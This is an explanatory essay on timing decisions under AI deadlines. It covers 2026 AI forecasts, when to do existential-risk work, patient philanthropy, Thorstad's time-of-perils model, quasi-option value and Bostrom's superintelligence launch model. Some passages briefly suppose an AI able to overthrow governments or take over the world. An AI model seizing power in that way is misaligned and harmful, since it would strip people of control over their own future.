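The calculation works only if people would notice the event. In Wiblin's interview, Ord says he can't rule out that transformative AI already exists behind closed doors, though he thinks it unlikely. A point of no return could be even harder to notice. If it had an even chance of passing unnoticed, a year with no sign of it would be only half as strong a reason to rule out that year, and the planner should keep some probability that it has already passed.

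### Forecasts of advanced AI in late 2026

Kokotajlo changed his forecast in response to new evidence, well before the presidential term ended. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, update their forecasts every few months. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

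One method that the AI Futures Project used in August starts from *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

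The result depends heavily on the doubling time. After an adjustment, surveys of staff at the AI developer Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo used five months partly because colleagues he trusts thought the growth was slower. The group also made forecasts from revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their views.

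In November, new evidence from inside Anthropic moved the forecasts much more. METR, an independent organisation that studies AI safety, spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

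In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

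These forecasts are not all about the same event:

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Current pace continues | About 1 in 3 within a year |
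| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | None stated | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, quoted by Ord | Full automation of remote work | None stated | Median 2045 |

Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his estimate in a podcast interview, according to a Japanese article on HeadTopics. Ord's essay also describes how, over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the wait until artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a person) fell from about 50 years to about five.

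The differences in definition explain part of the gap. An AI could take over research inside one company before it could do every expert's job and before the world's technological progress had doubled in speed. In Wiblin's interview, Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust. He thinks it might need six months to 20 years to perform well in senior jobs, depending on the job. Someone could therefore expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and Ord's threshold several years later.

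Researchers also disagree about whether AI-driven progress will speed itself up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ord, speaking in July, thought such an explosion was credible but unlikely, because coding might not be what holds research back, and new ideas might get harder to find as quickly as AI got better at finding them. METR's report is evidence against him on this point, since it found no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress, though it doesn't rule out bottlenecks appearing later.

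Forecasters also weigh this evidence differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier.

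Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in three months, partly because of one report. Such a large change is a reason for caution, because the forecast may move again, in either direction.

Conditions matter too. Until August, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that they wouldn't. The forecasts now leave out any deliberate slowdown, so a planner has to add it back. Suppose the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 38%:

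0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

A planner using any of these forecasts first has to decide which event would make the plan worthless. One critic objected that Ord's threshold is too vague, because people might disagree for years about whether AI had reached it. Ord replied that he wants to know the deadline for work on AI to have its effect, such as the date by which alignment must be solved. A forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs would be easier to check, but people would also have to forecast how that date relates to the one they care about.

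The expected value of a five-year project that expert-level AI would make worthless depends heavily on the forecast. On the November figures, the project would keep at most 35–65% of its value if nobody slowed AI down, and probably much less, since those figures cover only the period before 2028. On Ord's figures for transformative AI, it would keep 80%. A project ten times as good as the best fast alternative might be the right choice on either forecast, but if it is only 50% better, the choice depends on which forecast the planner believes.

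The choice between the one-year and seven-year plans depends on how likely AI is to stay below the threshold for another six years if it has not crossed it by the end of 2027. The November headline figures do not include this probability. They mostly concern the first year, when crossing the threshold would ruin both plans.

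## Acting now or saving effort and money for later

People who choose a training course, a new organisation or a fund left to grow give up results now in return for larger results later. Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on how much time they have and partly on what kind of work they are putting off.

### Which work to do early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord asks when a given amount of work on existential risk does the most good. He gives one reason to wait and four to start early.

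The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to foresee its form and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years working on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the most important risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that other AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. Moderate uncertainty can produce a reduction that large. If she has an even chance of avoiding each of the four mistakes, and the chances are independent, she has only a 1 in 16 chance of avoiding them all.

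*Course setting*, which means working out the right direction and switching to it, is more valuable early. Suppose a community trains 50 specialists a year to work on one risk when it should be training people with more general skills. It will have misdirected 100 people if it discovers the mistake after two years, and 500 if it takes ten.

*Self-improvement* is also more useful the sooner it happens, because people have longer to use what they gain. Ord's main example is education, and he includes only lasting improvements that need little upkeep. A deadline limits the time available to use them, so a three-year course that doubles what someone achieves each year is worth taking only if she has more than six years left in which her work can matter. With exactly six, she would work for three years at double the rate and achieve no more than if she had skipped the course and started work immediately.

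*Growth* means using effort now to get more effort later, for example by investing money or recruiting people. A group of 100 that grows by 20% a year has about 250 members after five years and 620 after ten. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. But growth slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to join, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

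*Serial depth* is the number of steps that have to be done one after another, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Suppose a safety technique needs five rounds of experiments, each taking two years and depending on the one before. The research will take ten years however many people work on it, so a team that needs the result by 2038 has to start by 2028. Ord did not know how far ahead real research has to begin. The business examples he had found involved a couple of years at most.

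He concluded that people should first build up general resources, such as money, skills, influence and supporters, and leave most specialised research until later. Some specialised research still has to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible, to win the respect of academics or to give a new movement something concrete to show.

This advice assumed that there was plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and the leading researchers among them gave 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, close to the survey's 2040 but only 12 years away. By his own reasoning, the balance should have moved a long way towards direct work, and further still if the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are right.

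When the EA Forum featured the essay again twelve years later, an editor asked readers whether the community should have spent more of that time building money, influence and general expertise. One reader thought so, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to tackle the largest problems. The movement may lack them, but that does not show it still has time to build them.

### The case for patient philanthropy

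Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money than for most resources, because a donor can wait and give it to whichever plan turns out to be best. *Patient philanthropy* means investing money to give it away much later, perhaps after a century or more. Its best-known advocate is the economist Philip Trammell. In the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he argues that donors who wait will have more money and can use what people learn in the meantime.

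A fund that grows 5% a year after inflation becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, adds that such a fund would also grow relative to everyone else's money. If it grew one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its share of the economy would be seven times as large after 200 years.

Patient donors also have to consider what other donors will do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models two donors who support the same cause, one of whom values benefits less the later they come. From the patient donor's point of view, the impatient one spends too much now and leaves too little for later. The patient donor's money therefore does the most good after the impatient donor's has run out. In the simplest version of the model, only the impatient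 donor gives at first, and only the patient donor gives afterwards.

In 2021, two US senators proposed requiring donors to pay out money held in special charitable accounts, which contained almost $150 billion. Trammell calculates that if impatient donors control most of a cause's funding, a compulsory minimum payout would be almost as bad for a small patient donor as losing the whole fund. The calculation takes the donor's patience as given, so it doesn't show that patience is wise.

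A deadline can cancel out the gain from investing money to spend later. Suppose a donor invests £1 at 5% for ten years and can use it only if transformative AI has not yet arrived. The investment grows to £1.63. At a constant hazard rate of 4.5% a year, which matches Ord's 1 in 5 chance over five years, the money has a 64% chance of still being usable. Its expected value is £1.04, so the donor gains almost nothing by waiting. At a hazard rate of 7% a year, the expected value is 81p, and it would be better to spend the money now.

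These figures assume that a pound will reduce the risk by as much in ten years as it does today, but nobody knows whether it will. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which favours investing to give later, acknowledges that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

Saved money may also be lost. Managers may invest it badly, a government may seize it, or later trustees may spend it on something the donor would have opposed. If the chance of losing the whole fund is 2% a year, the expected growth over 200 years falls from 17,000-fold to about 300-fold, and there is a 98% chance that nothing will be left. A 5% annual chance of loss cancels the investment return. Trammell accepts that there are financial risks and that society's values may change, but thinks the benefits of waiting are larger.

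Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that a donor could give the money to poor people now and let them invest it themselves. This is a strong objection to saving money meant for people alive today, but it has less force against saving to prevent a future catastrophe, since its victims may not have been born yet.

### Is the present unusually influential?

Saving is a mistake if today's opportunities are much better than later ones. MacAskill calls a time more *influential* the more good we can expect from spending a unit of resources then instead of investing it. He reported in a blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), that many people who share his concern for the very long-run future would put the chance that this century is the most influential of all above 30%, which he thinks is far too high.

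His definition takes knowledge into account. If today's donors have a 60% chance of choosing a plan that works and their successors will have an 80% chance, each pound will do a third more good on average if the successors spend it. Opportunities may also improve or get worse. If the best option later is equally likely to be twice as good as today's or half as good, it is 25% better on average, so the donor should wait. If it has only a 10% chance of being twice as good and is otherwise half as good, it is 35% worse on average, so the donor should spend now.

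One of MacAskill's arguments starts from the number of people who may ever live. If humanity spreads to other stars, there could be a trillion trillion future people. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that people alive today are among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. MacAskill does not think the evidence is strong enough to outweigh such a low initial probability.

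Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this assumes humanity will survive, while many people think the present is critical because it may not. If the size of the future is uncertain, the starting probability has to be an average over the possible sizes, and small futures count for a lot in that average. If a party is equally likely to have 2 guests or 2,000, the average number of guests is 1,001, but each guest's chance of being the host's favourite is about 1 in 4, because it is 1 in 2 if the party is small. Mogensen applies this to a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation. In that case a million people would be 1 in 7,700 of that generation, so the overall probability is at least 1 in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times as high as MacAskill's figure, and ordinary evidence could overcome that low starting probability.

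MacAskill also argues from history. Well-educated Europeans in 1600 had few opportunities to improve the distant future, because they knew little science and held moral views that now seem badly wrong. He thinks people are in a better position today than in 1920 or 1970, and he expects the trend to continue. Mogensen objects that MacAskill says little about whether influence also rose between earlier periods. The comparison mainly shows that people today have unusual influence, which may mean the present is special.

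Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing society's values as spending. Training AI safety researchers could be either. If it counts as investment, a funder could follow a rule to invest and still spend the whole budget on training this year.

The best evidence that the present is unusually influential is that people have only recently become able to destroy themselves. Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6, with most of the difference due to technology. The possibility of lock-in adds to the case, because if AI fixed the world's values, people alive beforehand could influence everything that followed. MacAskill accepts that this century may well be unusually influential but doesn't think it is likely to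 be the most influential.

A donor can often decide whether to give now or save without settling which century matters most. If a fund grows by 5% a year while the good that each pound can do falls by 8%, waiting reduces the good the fund can do by about 3% a year, even if some distant century will matter more than this one. Saving for that century makes sense only if the money is likely to last until then and to reach people who will use it well. For a plan with a deadline in the 2030s, the decision depends on how fast opportunities will get worse over the next decade.

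### A 2022 model of spending on AI safety

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how fast donors should spend on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their model assumes that a single funder controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has set aside for AI risk. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.) Each year the funder can buy research into making AI safe, buy influence over the companies and governments that develop it, or leave the money to grow.

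The aim is to make a success as likely as possible, where success might mean that AGI does not cause an existential catastrophe. The quantity to maximise is:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, given the research and influence the funder has built up. The discount rate, d, accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer set it at 2% a year, so a success in 2100 counts 21% as much as one in 2022.

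The calculation needs about 40 inputs. Cook chose the values, spending as little as five minutes on some of them. He assumed that money was growing by 20% a year, that this rate would gradually fall to 8.5%, and that doubling the research budget would produce only 1.23 times as much new research. He also assumed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much. This is a reason to buy influence early, but he also assumed that half of any influence disappears in less than three years, which is a reason to buy it late.

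Cook and Corlouer concluded that the funder should spend at least 5% of the money each year, and in some cases as much as 35%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. The table gives the approximate best rates for 2022 to 2030, averaged over the period.

| Median date for AGI | Success is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

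Difficulty has opposite effects in the first row and the other two because Q follows an S-shaped curve. The first efforts add little to the chance of success, later ones add much more, and the last ones add little again. If success is hard and AGI is far off, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but there is no time to save if AGI will probably arrive by 2030.

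The gain from choosing the best schedule also varies. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best schedule improves U by 39% in the case with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best simple two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than 35% but still above 3%, so the direction of the advice stayed the same.

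Spending sooner is better if the discount rate is higher or if extra spending loses its effect more slowly. Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. If the funder could spend 10% of the money in the last six months, U would rise by 36%. To their surprise, this possibility was also a reason to spend more beforehand.

The model leaves out safety research that other people pay for. Its authors think this omission is its greatest weakness, especially if AGI is a long way off. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, so a funder who thinks a campaign could slow AI development would need a different model.

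Cook and Corlouer's funding figures are out of date. They counted $32.3 billion across the effective altruism movement and assigned at least $4 billion of it to AI risk. Of the total, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who lost his fortune when FTX collapsed in November 2022, within weeks of the model's publication. Donors who had expected the total to grow instead lost more than half of it. In the model, halving the starting money lowers U by about 31%.

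The estimate of the actual spending rate was also uncertain. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer assumed that it had set aside at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion for the problem, which means it spent less than 3% of that money that year. If it had set aside only a tenth, the rate would have been 4.5%, close to the bottom of their recommended range.

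The timelines are also out of date. In October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040. By March 2026, the average forecast put AGI only about five years away. The model's earliest case, with a median of 2030, is now the closest to the Metaculus forecast, but 2030 was eight years away in 2022 and is only four years away now. Earlier dates favour faster spending, while having much less money favours slower spending, so working out a rate for today requires running the model again with current figures.

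### Whether meeting one deadline saves the whole future

The usual case for preventing extinction appeals to the huge number of people who could live later. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that this case is much weaker if humanity will go on facing high risks. He uses a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the risk of extinction in each century is always r. The expected value of the future is then:

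v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Suppose a plan meets its deadline and cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, but has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The value of the plan is therefore:

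(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The value of cutting risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and these effects cancel out. The next table shows this for a plan that cuts this century's risk by 10%.

| Risk per century | Extra chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Value of the plan |
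|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500v | 0.1v |

Even a plan that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of a hundred years of human life. That is a great deal, but a plan that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of v, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

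He then tries more generous assumptions, keeping the risk at 20%. If each century is worth more than the last, with the tenth worth ten times as much as the first, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v. If the tenth is worth a hundred times as much, the cut is worth 4.5v. A plan that cut the risk by 10% in every century, forever, would be worth about 0.56v. All of these are far below the astronomical values people often claim for preventing extinction.

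The result changes if risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is s per century, the plan is worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and never exceeds v. The second is the gain from reaching safety and can be very large. The next table comes from *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, and again uses a 10% cut in a risk of 20%.

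| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The paper compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, and the other only after a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on improving it. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left. Meeting a deadline therefore has astronomical value only if safety comes soon afterwards and lasts.

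### Will risk fall?

Sagan thought that humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and that it would be safer once its wisdom caught up. Ord similarly hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone instead of only its own people, it would have about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That would help, but the hypothesis requires a much larger effect.

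Others expect settling space to make humanity safer, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters make up only a tiny part of the risk Ord describes. An engineered disease could travel to Mars on a spacecraft, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists there could hold out against a superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth. Distant stars might offer better protection, but settling them would take many millennia.

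The economic argument is stronger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treat safety as a luxury. As people get richer, they gain less from buying more and have more to lose if civilisation ends, so a rich society should be willing to give up more consumption to be safe. In their model, new technology always adds to the danger, but the best policy eventually reduces risk faster than technology raises it, so risk first rises and then falls.

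Thorstad criticised an earlier version for treating consumption as the cause of the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. The 2024 version meets that objection by making technology the cause. Another of his objections still applies. The model assumes that a single planner chooses the best policy for everyone, but safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. The assumption is also far from how AI developers behave when they race one another.

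Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI deadlines, which is that a well-controlled superintelligent AI, or a world authority that used one, might prevent every later catastrophe. If so, the time of perils could end within decades, and surviving the arrival of AI would be enormously valuable. But an authority powerful enough to do this could also lock in bad values, so existential risk could remain even after the risk of extinction had ended.

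Anyone who expects a long future despite a high present risk is assuming some version of the time of perils hypothesis. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving a hundred. The hypothesis could still be false, because humanity may have no long future. But a planner does not have to be sure of it. If there is a 10% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.1% per century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, the plan is worth about 1.7v, or 17 times the simple result. The value returns to nearly 0.1v only if the planner is confident that the hypothesis is false.

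The benefit to people alive today can also be reason enough to meet a deadline. Thorstad accepts that some ways of reducing existential risk may be cheap enough to justify on this basis alone. In a world of 8 billion people, a plan that lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, whatever happens to the risk in later centuries.

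## Waiting to learn before an irreversible step

A council that drains a wetland to make farmland cannot get the same wetland back if it changes its mind. When a step is this hard to undo and better information is coming, people who compare only average results miss a reason to wait.

### The value of waiting

Suppose draining the wetland will bring in £60 million if the soil is fertile. If the soil is poor, the region will lose £40 million, mainly because the wetland will no longer protect a nearby town from floods. The two outcomes are equally likely, so draining yields £10 million on average, while leaving the wetland alone yields nothing. Based on this comparison, the council should drain it now.

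But a survey will show within two years whether the soil is fertile, and the council can pay the landowner £15 million to keep the land available until then. If the soil is fertile, the council will drain the wetland and gain £60 million. If it is poor, the council will leave the wetland alone. In millions of pounds:

value of waiting = ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 − 15 = 15

Waiting is therefore better than draining now, even though it costs more than draining now would yield on average.

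The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that delay can have this extra value. Arrow and Fisher called it *quasi-option value*, the extra value of delaying an irreversible step that comes from being able to use what people learn meanwhile. If D is the later value of developing the land, L is the later value of leaving it alone, and E means the average over the possible outcomes, then:

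quasi-option value = E[max(D, L)] − max(E[D], E[L])

The first term is the average result if the council learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the result if it has to choose on averages alone. For the wetland, the terms are £30 million and £10 million, so the quasi-option value is £20 million. This value is never negative, because a council that knows the facts can still make the choice it would have made without them. It is zero if the facts could not change the decision. If poor soil would still bring a profit of £5 million, the council would drain the wetland whatever the survey found, so it should not pay to wait for the survey.

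The result holds even if the decision-maker does not dislike risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, contrasts this result with the common practice of replacing uncertain benefits with their average, which he admits he had done himself.

The value of waiting depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's original case, information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. If the council can learn about the soil only by farming it, the council will learn nothing by waiting. It could instead drain a tenth of the wetland as a trial, for a tenth of the gain or loss, and pay to keep the rest available. On average this yields £13 million (½ × 60 − ½ × 4 − 15), still better than draining everything at once.

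The survey also has to be reliable. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time, waiting yields £10 million, the same as draining now. If it is less reliable than that, the council would do better to drain immediately.

### Investments as options

Businesses face the same choice when they consider building a factory that they could not resell for what it cost. In the 1990s the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a general theory of such decisions, now called *real options*. They compared an opportunity to invest with a call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests gives up the chance to wait for more information. Investing now is therefore justified only if the expected profit exceeds what the firm could expect from keeping the option. The theory applies to prices that keep changing as well as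 to a single piece of news like the survey.

Dixit and Pindyck measure the gain from being able to postpone, which for the wetland is £5 million (15 from waiting minus 10 from draining now). Fisher argued that their measure is equivalent to quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate disagreed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2004), because postponement also has effects that have nothing to do with information. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that the answer depends on what the decision-maker would do if no information were coming. The council would drain the wetland now, so the measures differ by the cost of postponement:

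20 (value of the information) − 15 (cost of postponement) = 5

A large quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. It has to be larger than what the wait costs.

### When the option may disappear

So far the council has been certain that it can still drain the wetland in two years. Now suppose there is a chance q that parliament bans drainage before the survey is finished. The council still pays the landowner, but it can use a good result only if there is no ban:

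value of waiting = 30(1 − q) − 15

This falls below £10 million once q exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. A 9% chance of a ban passing in each of the two years would be enough to make draining now the better choice. If the survey were right only 95% of the time, the limit for q would fall to about 9%.

Options can also disappear without a ban. For example, the normal starting dates for two missions to the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed before astronomers knew whether it would hit the Moon.

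### When both choices are irreversible

Arrow and Fisher's result favours leaving the wetland alone because the council can always drain it later. In climate policy, both delaying and acting quickly have effects that are hard to reverse. If governments delay, carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, where much of it stays for centuries. But if they cut emissions quickly, they spend money on power stations and grids that they cannot fully recover if warming turns out milder than they feared. The OECD notes that, in general, the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, especially when the money goes on equipment with only one use. The economist Charles Kolstad examined the conflict between these two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy.

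With the wetland figures, a government that cuts emissions now gains 60 if warming is severe and loses 40 if it is mild, with equal chances. If it waits, it loses 15 but learns which is true. Emissions during the wait do permanent damage, so late cuts bring only part of the 60. Whether the government should wait depends on how much of the benefit it would lose by waiting and how much it would waste if early cuts proved unnecessary.

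| Share of the benefit lost by waiting | Value of waiting | Acting now is better if unnecessary cuts would waste less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 30 |
| 10% | 12 | 36 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 45 |
| 50% | 0 | 60 |

When the waste is 40, the government should wait if waiting would lose 10% of the benefit, but act if waiting would lose 25%. Irreversibility alone therefore gives no general reason to wait or to act. Someone who argues for waiting because the investment is irreversible, or for acting because the damage is, has considered only one of the two possible losses.

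### The Collingridge dilemma

New technologies pose a similar problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Before a technology is widely used, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it may be so widespread that changing it is very expensive. Waiting for information does not solve the problem, since people learn most about a technology by using it.

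Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions correctable, so that people can use a technology, find the mistakes and still fix them. In the wetland example, if the council could drain the land in a way that let it restore the flood protection, poor soil might cost it only £10 million instead of £40 million. Draining now would then yield £25 million on average, compared with £15 million for waiting. The council could therefore spend up to £10 million on making the step correctable and still do at least as well as by waiting.

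This works only if people find the mistake before it becomes too expensive to correct. The railway network described earlier starts at 100 kilometres and doubles every five years, and the government can afford to convert at most 1,600. If engineers discover in year 15 that the track is the wrong width, the network is 800 kilometres long and the government can still convert it. If they discover it in year 25, the network is 3,200 kilometres long, which is too much to convert. If the government had slowed construction so that the network doubled every ten years, it would have had until year 40. Slower growth can thus give people more time to find and correct a mistake, even when nobody yet knows what the mistake will be.

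Somebody must also be willing to make the correction. Farmers who have settled on the drained land will oppose restoring the wetland, for example. If the chance that the council will really restore it is c, draining now yields:

30 − ½ × [10c + 40(1 − c)] = 10 + 15c

This is better than waiting as long as c is above 1 in 3. But if an uncorrected mistake would cost £400 million instead of £40 million, c would have to be at least about 95%. Collingridge's remedy is therefore a good guide for technologies whose harms are moderate and appear early. It is much weaker for those that could do enormous harm before anyone reacts, and it is no help after a mistake that kills everyone. Only some AI decisions can be corrected. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose files people have already downloaded.

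### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Launching *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, might be impossible to undo. But waiting has irreversible consequences too, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long to wait. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. A patient might put off the surgery in the hope of a safer operation, but cannot put it off forever.

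His analysis takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who are already alive. It also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, digital minds with moral status and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence would give people only 60 more years on average, the limit is 33%.

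The next model allows for delay. Safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best time to launch is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ − m₁)⁻¹(m₀ + r)]

Here p is the risk if people launch today, and r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

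The formula weighs the risk of dying from the launch against the risk of dying while waiting for it. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or about 2% of the population, would have survived if the launch had gone ahead. Because the gain and the loss are about equal, the best delay is short, about eight months.

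| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

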